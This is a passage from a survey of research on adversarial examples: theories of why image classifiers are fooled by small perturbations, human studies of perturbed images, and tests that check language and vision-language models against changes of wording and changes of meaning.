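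Altering the image also affects the two kinds of perturbation differently. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked images. Images from a standard attack kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions whose error stays low when the network's weights change slightly, cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L-infinity change needed to alter shared features stayed at about 0.013. Training on adversarial examples raised that average to about 0.051.

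The cut-off of 0.10 is a convention, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds. Their score measures only whether similar networks react alike, and networks of the same design, trained on the same data, could share a mistake unrelated to the classes. Their relabelling test makes this less likely. Training on perturbations that did not transfer gave an accuracy on ordinary images of only 7.8% with a fixed rule and 11.3% with random targets, which is about chance.

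### When features share the same dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. In this line of research, a feature is a property, such as "has fur", that a network represents as a direction in its internal activity. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions are not all at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

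Suppose a network has only two internal numbers for three features and answers with the one that it reads most strongly. It stores cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and fox as (0.6, 0.8). To read a feature, it multiplies its internal state by that feature's direction and adds up the products. If an input contains the features in the amounts *a*, *b* and *c*, the readings are

cat: a + 0.6c
dog: b + 0.8c
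fox: c + 0.6a + 0.8b.

An input with a single feature always gets the right answer, since that feature has the highest reading. But a small change to all three amounts can cause an error:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original amounts | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Original readings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Perturbation | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| New amounts | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| New readings | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

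The input still contains four times as much cat as fox, but the network classifies it as fox. The perturbation changes the dog feature most, though dog is neither the original class nor the new one. With thousands of features, an attack can spread such changes over many unrelated ones, which would explain why the perturbation looks meaningless.

If the network had three internal numbers, it could give each feature its own dimension. The new readings would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the answer would still be "cat". Even in two dimensions, spacing the three directions evenly at 120 degrees would prevent any attack of this kind, because the highest reading would always belong to the feature with the largest amount.

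Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove which perturbation is the most efficient in a linear network of this type. Each feature should change in proportion to

its direction · (direction of the new class − direction of the old class).

In the example this gives −0.4 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.4 for fox, the same proportions as in the table. In small artificial networks, a standard attack found perturbations almost parallel to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

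Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the features in the training data were correlated. When the features were independent, networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced CIFAR-10 networks to pass everything through a narrow last layer and measured how well interference between the ten classes in that layer predicted the effects of an attack. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks were poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not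 necessary. Interference in earlier layers may matter more, but they could not measure it as directly.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. For a real ImageNet network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to split a network's activity into separate features, and found that these worked better on robust networks, which is consistent with those networks having less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Nobody has yet reduced superposition directly in a real network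 to see whether the network becomes more robust.

Superposition and the features view are compatible. According to Gorton and Lewis, a new classifier can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts in another way. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that an attack could easily swamp. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer to store in the same space. However, the strong features were 30 times as large, so dropping the weak ones did little harm to the network's performance. In real images, fragile features can contribute much more to accuracy.

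### The size of the region assigned to each class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. If this set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will be close to it, and a small perturbation will move the image into it.

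To explore the region for "cat", they started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw a cat. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² ÷ sum of the squared variances,

with one variance for each independent direction. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 10.

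| Images and network | Dimensions of the input | Network's region for a class | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Most of the images found still looked like static. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had equally large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the networks with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, which lay further from random images. The robust networks' smallest regions contained a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

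In a simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid placed at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. For comparison, the squared distance between two random points is about 512.

The correlation across real networks is harder to interpret. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about correctly classified test images, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for them and may make their regions look smaller. The search also starts from static. If a region lies close to every starting point, the images hardly change and keep most of the static's variety, so the measured dimension partly reflects the distance it is supposed to explain. Finally, people recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures as well as in natural photographs, so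 the human region must be larger than the table suggests.

### A real feature in the wrong place

The accounts differ in what a perturbation does and in what should make a network less vulnerable:

| Account | What the perturbation does | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | It reverses patterns that predict the class in ordinary images. | Preventing the network from using these patterns, possibly at some cost in accuracy |
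| Bugs | It exploits a peculiarity of one trained network. | Less overfitting and smoother training |
| Superposition | It activates many features that interfere with the class. | More dimensions, fewer features or a better arrangement |
| High-dimensional regions | It takes a short step into a region that the network wrongly assigns to the class. | Shrinking the region to images that people would accept |

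If a perturbation exploits a bug, the new decision has no basis in the data, and all sides can agree that it is a fault. The judgment is harder if the perturbation carries a feature that predicts the new class. Suppose that 99% of the photographs with a certain faint texture show cats. A classifier that uses this texture will usually be right, and when an attacker adds it to a photograph of a dog, the classifier responds to a feature that does predict "cat". The decision is still wrong because the photograph shows a dog. The attacker has added the texture without the cat that usually appears with it.

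How strongly a pattern indicates a class depends on how it got into the image. Stutz and colleagues concluded that the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' task changes the true class, because inputs with those weak features almost always belong to the other class. This is correct for natural inputs, but if an attacker has altered the inputs, the weak features are evidence of the attack, and only the strong feature still indicates the original class.

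A pattern can also stop predicting its class without an attacker. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images with blur, noise, compression and similar defects. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. A network trained to ignore fragile patterns started lower, at 76.08%, but fell only to 45.78%. It also did better on the degraded images in three of the other four collections, all except PneumoniaMNIST. A laboratory whose images always match the training data would benefit from the fragile patterns, but one that changes its scanner or compresses its files might do better without them.

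## Do small image changes alter the class that people see?

A perturbation ball is a fair test of robustness only if no change inside it alters the true class. For photographs and handwritten digits, the true class is usually whatever people see, so researchers have shown people altered images and asked what they see. Some looked for the smallest changes that turn one class into another. Others took images from attacks on a network and checked whether people still recognised them.

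### A formal definition of excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues defined excessive invariance in 2018. Write D(x) for the classifier's decision about an input *x*, and o(x) for the class that an oracle, such as a person, gives it. An altered input x* exposes excessive invariance if

D(x*) = D(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

A stricter version requires the network to give both inputs identical final scores, not just the same decision. To produce such pairs, Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image. For ImageNet, the classifier uses only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each class. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had the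 same class probabilities as the first. They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence in the image.

Without a limit on the size of the change, this definition does not separate excessive invariance from oversensitivity. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a 3 as "8". This is oversensitivity if the picture is seen as an altered version of another 3 that the classifier got right, since its decision changed without good reason, but excessive invariance if the picture is seen as an altered 8, since its decision stayed the same although the digit changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the altered image to lie within a radius ε of an original that the classifier got right.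 The altered image must also belong to some class, so a digit smeared into a blot doesn't count.

### Turning one digit into another

The same five researchers had already built such changes in an earlier paper, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained strongly robust networks. To alter a handwritten 8 by changing few pixels, their program works as follows:

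1. It takes the training images of all other digits and adds rotated, shifted, slanted and resized copies.
2. It picks the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
3. It marks the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into clusters.
4. It applies various combinations of these clusters to the 8 and uses a generative network to judge which result looks most like a real digit of the new class.

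The program changes an average of about 26 of an image's 784 pixels. For L-infinity changes, a simpler program blends the original with a picture of another digit, changing each pixel's value by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. None of these methods uses the network under test.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All viewers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues report how often the altered digits received a new label:

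| Type of change | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

Some of these figures depend on how much agreement one requires. According to the 2019 paper, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 digits with few changed pixels. At least 70% kept the original label for 34 digits, and no label reached 70% for the other 18. Requiring 70% agreement lowers the figure for the program's changes of 0.3 from 21% to 14%. The 88% for handmade changes already meets this requirement.

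These results show that radii estimated from the distances between examples can be too large. The closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, and half that distance gives a radius of about 0.37. But a change of 0.3 can turn some digits into others, and a careful person with an image editor can alter most digits at 0.4.

### Robust networks keep the old answer

Tramèr and colleagues next measured how often networks agreed with people on the digits that people had relabelled. The defended networks in this table include one trained on adversarial examples, as well as Binary-ABS and L0 Sparse. Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white and compares the result with a generative model of each digit, and L0 Sparse filters the image to remove changes to a few pixels. An asterisk marks changes that a defence was not meant to withstand.

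| Network | Unaltered digits | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on adversarial examples, L-infinity 0.3 | 99% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 Sparse | 99% | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

The design of Binary-ABS shows how one defence can cause both results. If somebody raises a row of black pixels from 0 to 0.4, people see a new grey stroke, but the network turns those pixels back to black, so it removes meaningful strokes along with noise.

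The table alone is weak evidence that defences cause the fault. It includes only 21 relabelled digits at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% means seven correct answers. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the digits with few changed pixels and on none with changes of 0.3. The network trained on adversarial examples, at 56%, was no worse than the undefended one by those figures.

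Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from networks they trained at radii from 0 to 0.4. The networks' agreement with people about the relabelled digits fell as the training radius grew, even at radii below 0.1. Training at 0.2 also made a network more likely to ignore meaningful changes of 0.3 or more, whereas resistance to ordinary attacks hardly extends beyond the training radius.

A mathematical proof of robustness does not prevent the fault. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct,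 but it guarantees the original label even when people no longer see that digit.

### Why a fixed radius cannot prevent both faults

Tramèr and colleagues explain the conflict with the smallest change that moves an input *x* into another class:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ belongs to another class.

If the distance measure matches human judgement poorly, some changes larger than ε* do not alter the class. A network trained with a radius up to ε* may still be oversensitive to these changes. Training with a radius above ε* makes the network ignore a change that does alter the class.

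In an ImageNet example from the 2019 paper, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a tennis ball has an L2 size of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry has a size of only 23.2. A classifier that keeps its label for every change of up to 24.3 must therefore give the strawberry image the same label as the tennis ball.

A better distance measure would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. A perfect measure would always place images of the same class closer to each other than to images of any other class, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest neighbour.

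This argument does not explain why training at radii below 0.1, which rarely alter a digit, also made networks more invariant. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that standard datasets contain features that are too robust. Suppose the first number in each input is +0.5 or −0.5 and its sign is the true class. The second number is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only the second number is right 99% of the time and withstands every shift below 1. But a shift of 0.51 in the first number can change the true class without changing this classifier's output.

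In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although nobody defines an 8 that way. Such shortcuts are possible because the dataset's digits are all centred and straightened. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

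The experiments support only half of the claim that each defence makes the other fault worse. They measured how training against oversensitivity affects excessive invariance, but not whether a defence against excessive invariance makes a network more sensitive to noise. The support for that second half comes from the argument about distances.

### Beyond handwritten digits

A change of 0.4 on MNIST is 102 of 255 brightness steps, about thirteen times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and people can hardly miss it. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite smaller changes from other studies. L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into another. A pattern of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

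All these changes exceed RobustBench's perturbation limits, so they do not show that its tests are unfair. But they do count against the defences that have aimed for robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Attack images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on CIFAR-10 images altered within the usual limit of 8/255. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack and misclassified the other 2,629. Three people classified all 2,629 altered images, rated their confidence in each answer as high or low, and then classified the clean versions. GPT-4, a general AI model that accepts images, served as a fourth rater for the altered images.

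People averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, 25% lower than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

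These images limit the score a network can reach. If people would classify the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. A network that classified every image as people do could not score much higher, because the benchmark still requires the original label when the altered image shows something else. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

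About 72% of the images that fooled the network still showed the original class, so the fixed-radius rule is right about most of the network's errors, but not all. Even a perfect correction for the invalid images leaves a gap of 17 percentage points between the network and people.

The numbers are rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The raters also got some clean versions wrong, so the attack may not have caused all 727 invalid images. But nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right. If people would misclassify some of those, the human ceiling is lower than 90.46%.

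### Why attacks on robust networks affect people more

It probably matters that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a robust network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared attacks on ordinary and robust networks. Online participants saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

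Changes computed on a robust network had a large effect on what people saw, while changes of the same size computed on an ordinary network had almost none. With the robust network's changes at an L2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same L2 size, did not have this effect. The effect of a change of a given size therefore depends heavily on its direction.

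The attacks that aimed for any wrong answer worked about equally well at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, which suggests that short viewing time did not cause these errors. Bartoldson and colleagues add that attacks on ordinary networks have fooled people only when they had little time to answer, whereas extra time may not help with images made by attacking robust networks.

The size of the changes is a more serious limit. Altering 90% of people's answers took changes with an L2 size of 30, ten times the robust network's training radius of 3. Shifting every number in such a photograph by 4/255, the most that RobustBench allows for ImageNet, gives an L2 size of about 6. A change of 30 is about five times that, though Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random noise of that size does not disturb people. People also needed changes about twice as large as the robust network did to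 be misled equally often.

A likely explanation is that training on adversarial examples stops a network from relying on faint patterns that people don't use. An attacker then has to alter shapes and textures that people use too. If so, as defences improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will be on images whose class really has changed, and a benchmark that always requires the original label will become less informative.

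### Guessing the network's answer

A person can notice that a picture somewhat resembles another class without changing their mind about what it shows. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants. In seven, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to work out what those answers were. Many of the images were abstract patterns, but three experiments used altered digits, photographs or objects.

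Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance, and found that most did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people matched the network:

| Altered images | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement by guessing |
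|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with the nine other digits as options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, two options | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D objects with an altered surface, two options | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ so much because even a tiny margin counted as beating chance. In one experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, two matches were enough. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of that experiment matched the network on even half of the images.

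How often people agreed with the network also depended on the answer options. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the abstract patterns with four labels each. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels named objects with similar colours or shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could also pass for a lighter or a table lamp. People in the original experiments may often have used colour and shape to rule out options, without seeing the object that the network named.

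Neither set of results shows that the true class changed. In the digit experiment, participants could not choose the original digit, which most of them would presumably have picked. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda picture that a network classifies as a gibbon after tiny changes to every pixel. People have recognised objects in perturbations that were isolated and magnified, but that is much easier than seeing them in the altered photograph.

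### Noticing that an image has changed

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each participant judged 50 images: ten photographs, each in its original form and with L-infinity changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They identified changes of 4/255 over half the time and changes of 8/255 over 80% of the time.

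For these photographs, a radius of 8/255 therefore cannot be defended on the usual ground that people cannot see the difference. But a visible change need not alter the class, since someone who sees faint noise on a photograph of a sparrow still sees a sparrow. The changes were also easier to find because the instructions showed participants examples beforehand.

The maximum size of a change does not by itself determine whether people will notice it, let alone whether they will see another class. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested another attack and reports that people identified only 27.4% of altered images at a size limit of 8 and 42% at a limit of 16. The two studies used different images and attacks, so the difference between their results could have several causes.

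### Do robust networks draw boundaries where people do?

A network can classify photographs consistently under small changes and still classify other images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images on which robust networks disagree, then asked people which network was right.

They took four strong ImageNet networks trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they assigned one class to each network, for example "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. An evolutionary search then adjusted the input to an image generator until each network predicted its assigned class with high confidence. With eight classes and six pairs of networks, this produced 1,008 images. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image, choosing between the two classes without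 a time limit and reporting how certain they were.

Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it only about half the time.

The two networks compared on each image gave opposite answers, so each participant agreed with exactly one of them. The average agreement across the four networks therefore had to be 50%, but individual networks could have been far from that average. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues confirmed that a network whose boundaries matched people's could have agreed with them about 86% of the time, while the others fell below 50%. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

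Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench give a better estimate of the general gap between networks and people, because the search had not targeted them. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants noticeably more often, but all 17 came from the top of the leaderboard, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of robust accuracy.

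The forced choice leaves some uncertainty because some of the generated images were ambiguous and participants could not answer "neither" or name a third class. This cannot explain the whole gap, since the four targeted networks also stayed near 50% when participants said they were certain. However, the images came from a generator and did not have to lie close to any photograph, so the study shows that robust networks and people disagree about unusual images, but not that they disagree inside the perturbation balls used to train the networks.

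Robust training may still help a network match human judgement. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones. Robust training seems to bring a network closer to people in some respects but leave its behaviour unconstrained across most of the space between photographs.

It can also make a network more fragile in other respects. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, altered pictures by adjusting the inner layers of an image generator. Early layers control coarse features such as an object's shape, and late layers control fine ones such as texture. Five people judged whether each altered picture still showed its original class. The table gives the average size of the adjustment needed to produce a chosen wrong answer,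 so a higher number means a more robust network:

| Network of the same design | Coarse changes | Fine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89 | 7.4 |
| Robust, trained on L2 attacks | 33 | 141 |
| Robust, trained on L-infinity attacks | 29 | 102 |

The robust networks withstood much larger changes to fine features, but only much smaller changes to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that robust networks have to rely more on coarse features because they can no longer use fine textures. This makes them more sensitive to changes in shape, even when people still see the same kind of object.

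Much less is known about large image changes that should alter a network's decision but don't. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps a network respond correctly to these large changes. The experiments on MNIST suggest that robustness may instead make the network less likely to change its decision, at least when the large change draws a new digit.

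## Telling changes of meaning from changes of wording in text

The number of words that differ between two sentences is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Adding "not" to "The film is worth seeing" reverses its meaning, while rewriting it as "You should go and see this film" changes nearly every word but keeps the verdict. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of how language models represent meaning, pairs a request to describe the hunting behaviour of cats with the same request with "hunting" changed to "sleeping", which needs a completely different answer.

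Many researchers nevertheless carried the perturbation ball over from images to text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a tester can draw a ball around the embedding and require a constant output inside it. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that almost no point in such a ball corresponds to a word, so a classifier can fail the test on an input nobody could type. Words used in similar contexts also tend to have similar embeddings, so the ball around "good" may contain "bad", and a classifier of film reviews can then pass the test only by getting one of them wrong. And replacing single words never turns "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", so the test misses many ways of saying the same thing.

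Their alternative is a version of the true-class view. A linguistic rule, such as negation, rewrites a sentence, and an ideal judge supplies the right answer for the result. If a classifier's accuracy is *p* before the rewriting and p′ after it, the classifier is semantically robust to that rule when

p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. After "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good", the classifier has to change its answer to keep its accuracy.

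### A test with two halves

A paired test looks for both faults in the four-case table, oversensitivity and excessive invariance. Each item gets some edits that keep its meaning, after which the answer should stay the same, and some that change its meaning, after which the answer should change. The following four sentences are enough to catch three bad classifiers of film reviews:

| Sentence | Right answer | Always answers "positive" | Switches after any edit | Switches if more than two words differ |
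|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is worth seeing. (original) | Positive | Right | Right | Right |
| The movie is worth seeing. | Positive | Right | Wrong | Right |
| You should go and see this film. | Positive | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The film is not worth seeing. | Negative | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The classifier that always answers "positive" passes the half of the test where edits keep the meaning, so it would get a perfect score on a test made only of paraphrases. The classifier that switches its answer after any edit passes the half where edits change the meaning. The classifier that applies a fixed radius to text fails in both halves. A different radius would not help, because the "movie" edit keeps the meaning and the "not" edit changes it, but each alters a single word.

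### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Research on edits that change a text's meaning grew out of work on classifiers that learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

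A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would get 50%. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the revised reviews correctly. Classifiers trained only on the originals had relied partly on words that tend to accompany a verdict, such as words naming the film's genre. The workers who revised the reviews reversed the verdict but left those words in place, so the words stopped predicting it. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who look for the simplest edit may alter only a few of the relevant features, so a classifier trained on their edits may learn too little about the others.

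Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used such edits for testing. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, most of which have a different right answer from the original. Experts on the dataset write them without checking which edits fool a model. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite, since those change a model's decision and leave the right answer alone. They built contrast sets for ten datasets and counted a set as passed only if the model got the original and every altered version right. Here are four of the results:

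| Task | Score on original items | Score on altered items | Sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a passage support a "yes"? | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

In the last task, one example is "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If that phrase is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs to "demanded". The program mostly kept its original answer whatever followed "with".

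Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on edits that other team members had written. They scored 93.9% on altered film reviews and 94.3% on the originals, so harder items do not explain the model's losses there. On a reading task, however, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder items probably explain part of the model's 15-point drop.

These models are several generations old, but the method has a limit that also applies to newer ones. If a task has two possible answers and every edit reverses the correct one, a classifier can pass every contrast set by getting the originals right and switching its answer after any edit. Contrast sets therefore need to be used with paraphrases, which change the wording but not the correct answer.

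### Tests that score both halves

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measures separately how models respond to changes of wording and changes of meaning. The models take a picture and a caption and compute how well the two match. Lee used 40,000 photographs with five human captions each. A program reworded the captions, for example by adding "a photo of", and made false captions by replacing one object, colour or number with another. The invariance error is the average change in the matching score after a rewording, so lower is better. The positive rate is the share of comparisons in which the human caption scores higher than the false one, and guessing would give 50%.

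| Model | Invariance error | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 89.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | 47.4% |

Sensitivity to rewording and sensitivity to changes of meaning need to be measured separately. Rewording moves SigLIP large's scores almost as little as OpenCLIP's, but SigLIP large can hardly tell a true caption from a false one. Even the good models do worse on some kinds of edit. EVA02-CLIP preferred the human caption in 95.6% of cases when the other caption had the wrong object, but in only 76.5% when it had the wrong number.

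The invariance errors are hard to compare between models, because a model whose scores are more spread out also shows larger changes. The positive rate avoids that problem. But the SigLIP models do well on ordinary tests of matching pictures with text, so a rate at or below chance is surprising enough to need replication. Some "false" captions may be true, for instance when "dog" becomes "cat" in the caption of a photograph that shows both.

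Mathematics allows a stricter test because a statement's truth does not depend on anyone's judgment. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took computer-checked theorems, reworded each in up to eight equivalent ways, such as writing 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, and asked nine language models whether each statement was true. Of the 43 theorems that all nine models accepted in their original form, DeepSeek V3 rejected 4.7% in at least one rewording, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 41.9%. When Thomas and Thomas repeated each question eight times, nearly all of Haiku's reversals persisted, so they were not random variation.

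For the other half, they gave each of 50 theorems a false sibling by making one subtle edit, such as dropping a condition, and then reworded the siblings too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every version correctly for 74% of the true theorems and 86% of the false siblings. Haiku did so for 50% and 82%. Rewording therefore made these two models reject true theorems more often than it made them accept false ones. This could not have been found with a test that had no false siblings, and a model that always answered "true" would have ranked first on such a test.

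### Tests of rewording alone

Most large studies still test only changes that preserve meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 language models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. They used a language model to replace words with synonyms in one version and to rearrange sentences in another, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points with synonyms and 1.64 points with rearranged sentences. The ranking of the models barely changed on MMLU but changed more on a reading test and a set of clinical questions, even though synonyms lowered the average scores less on those two.

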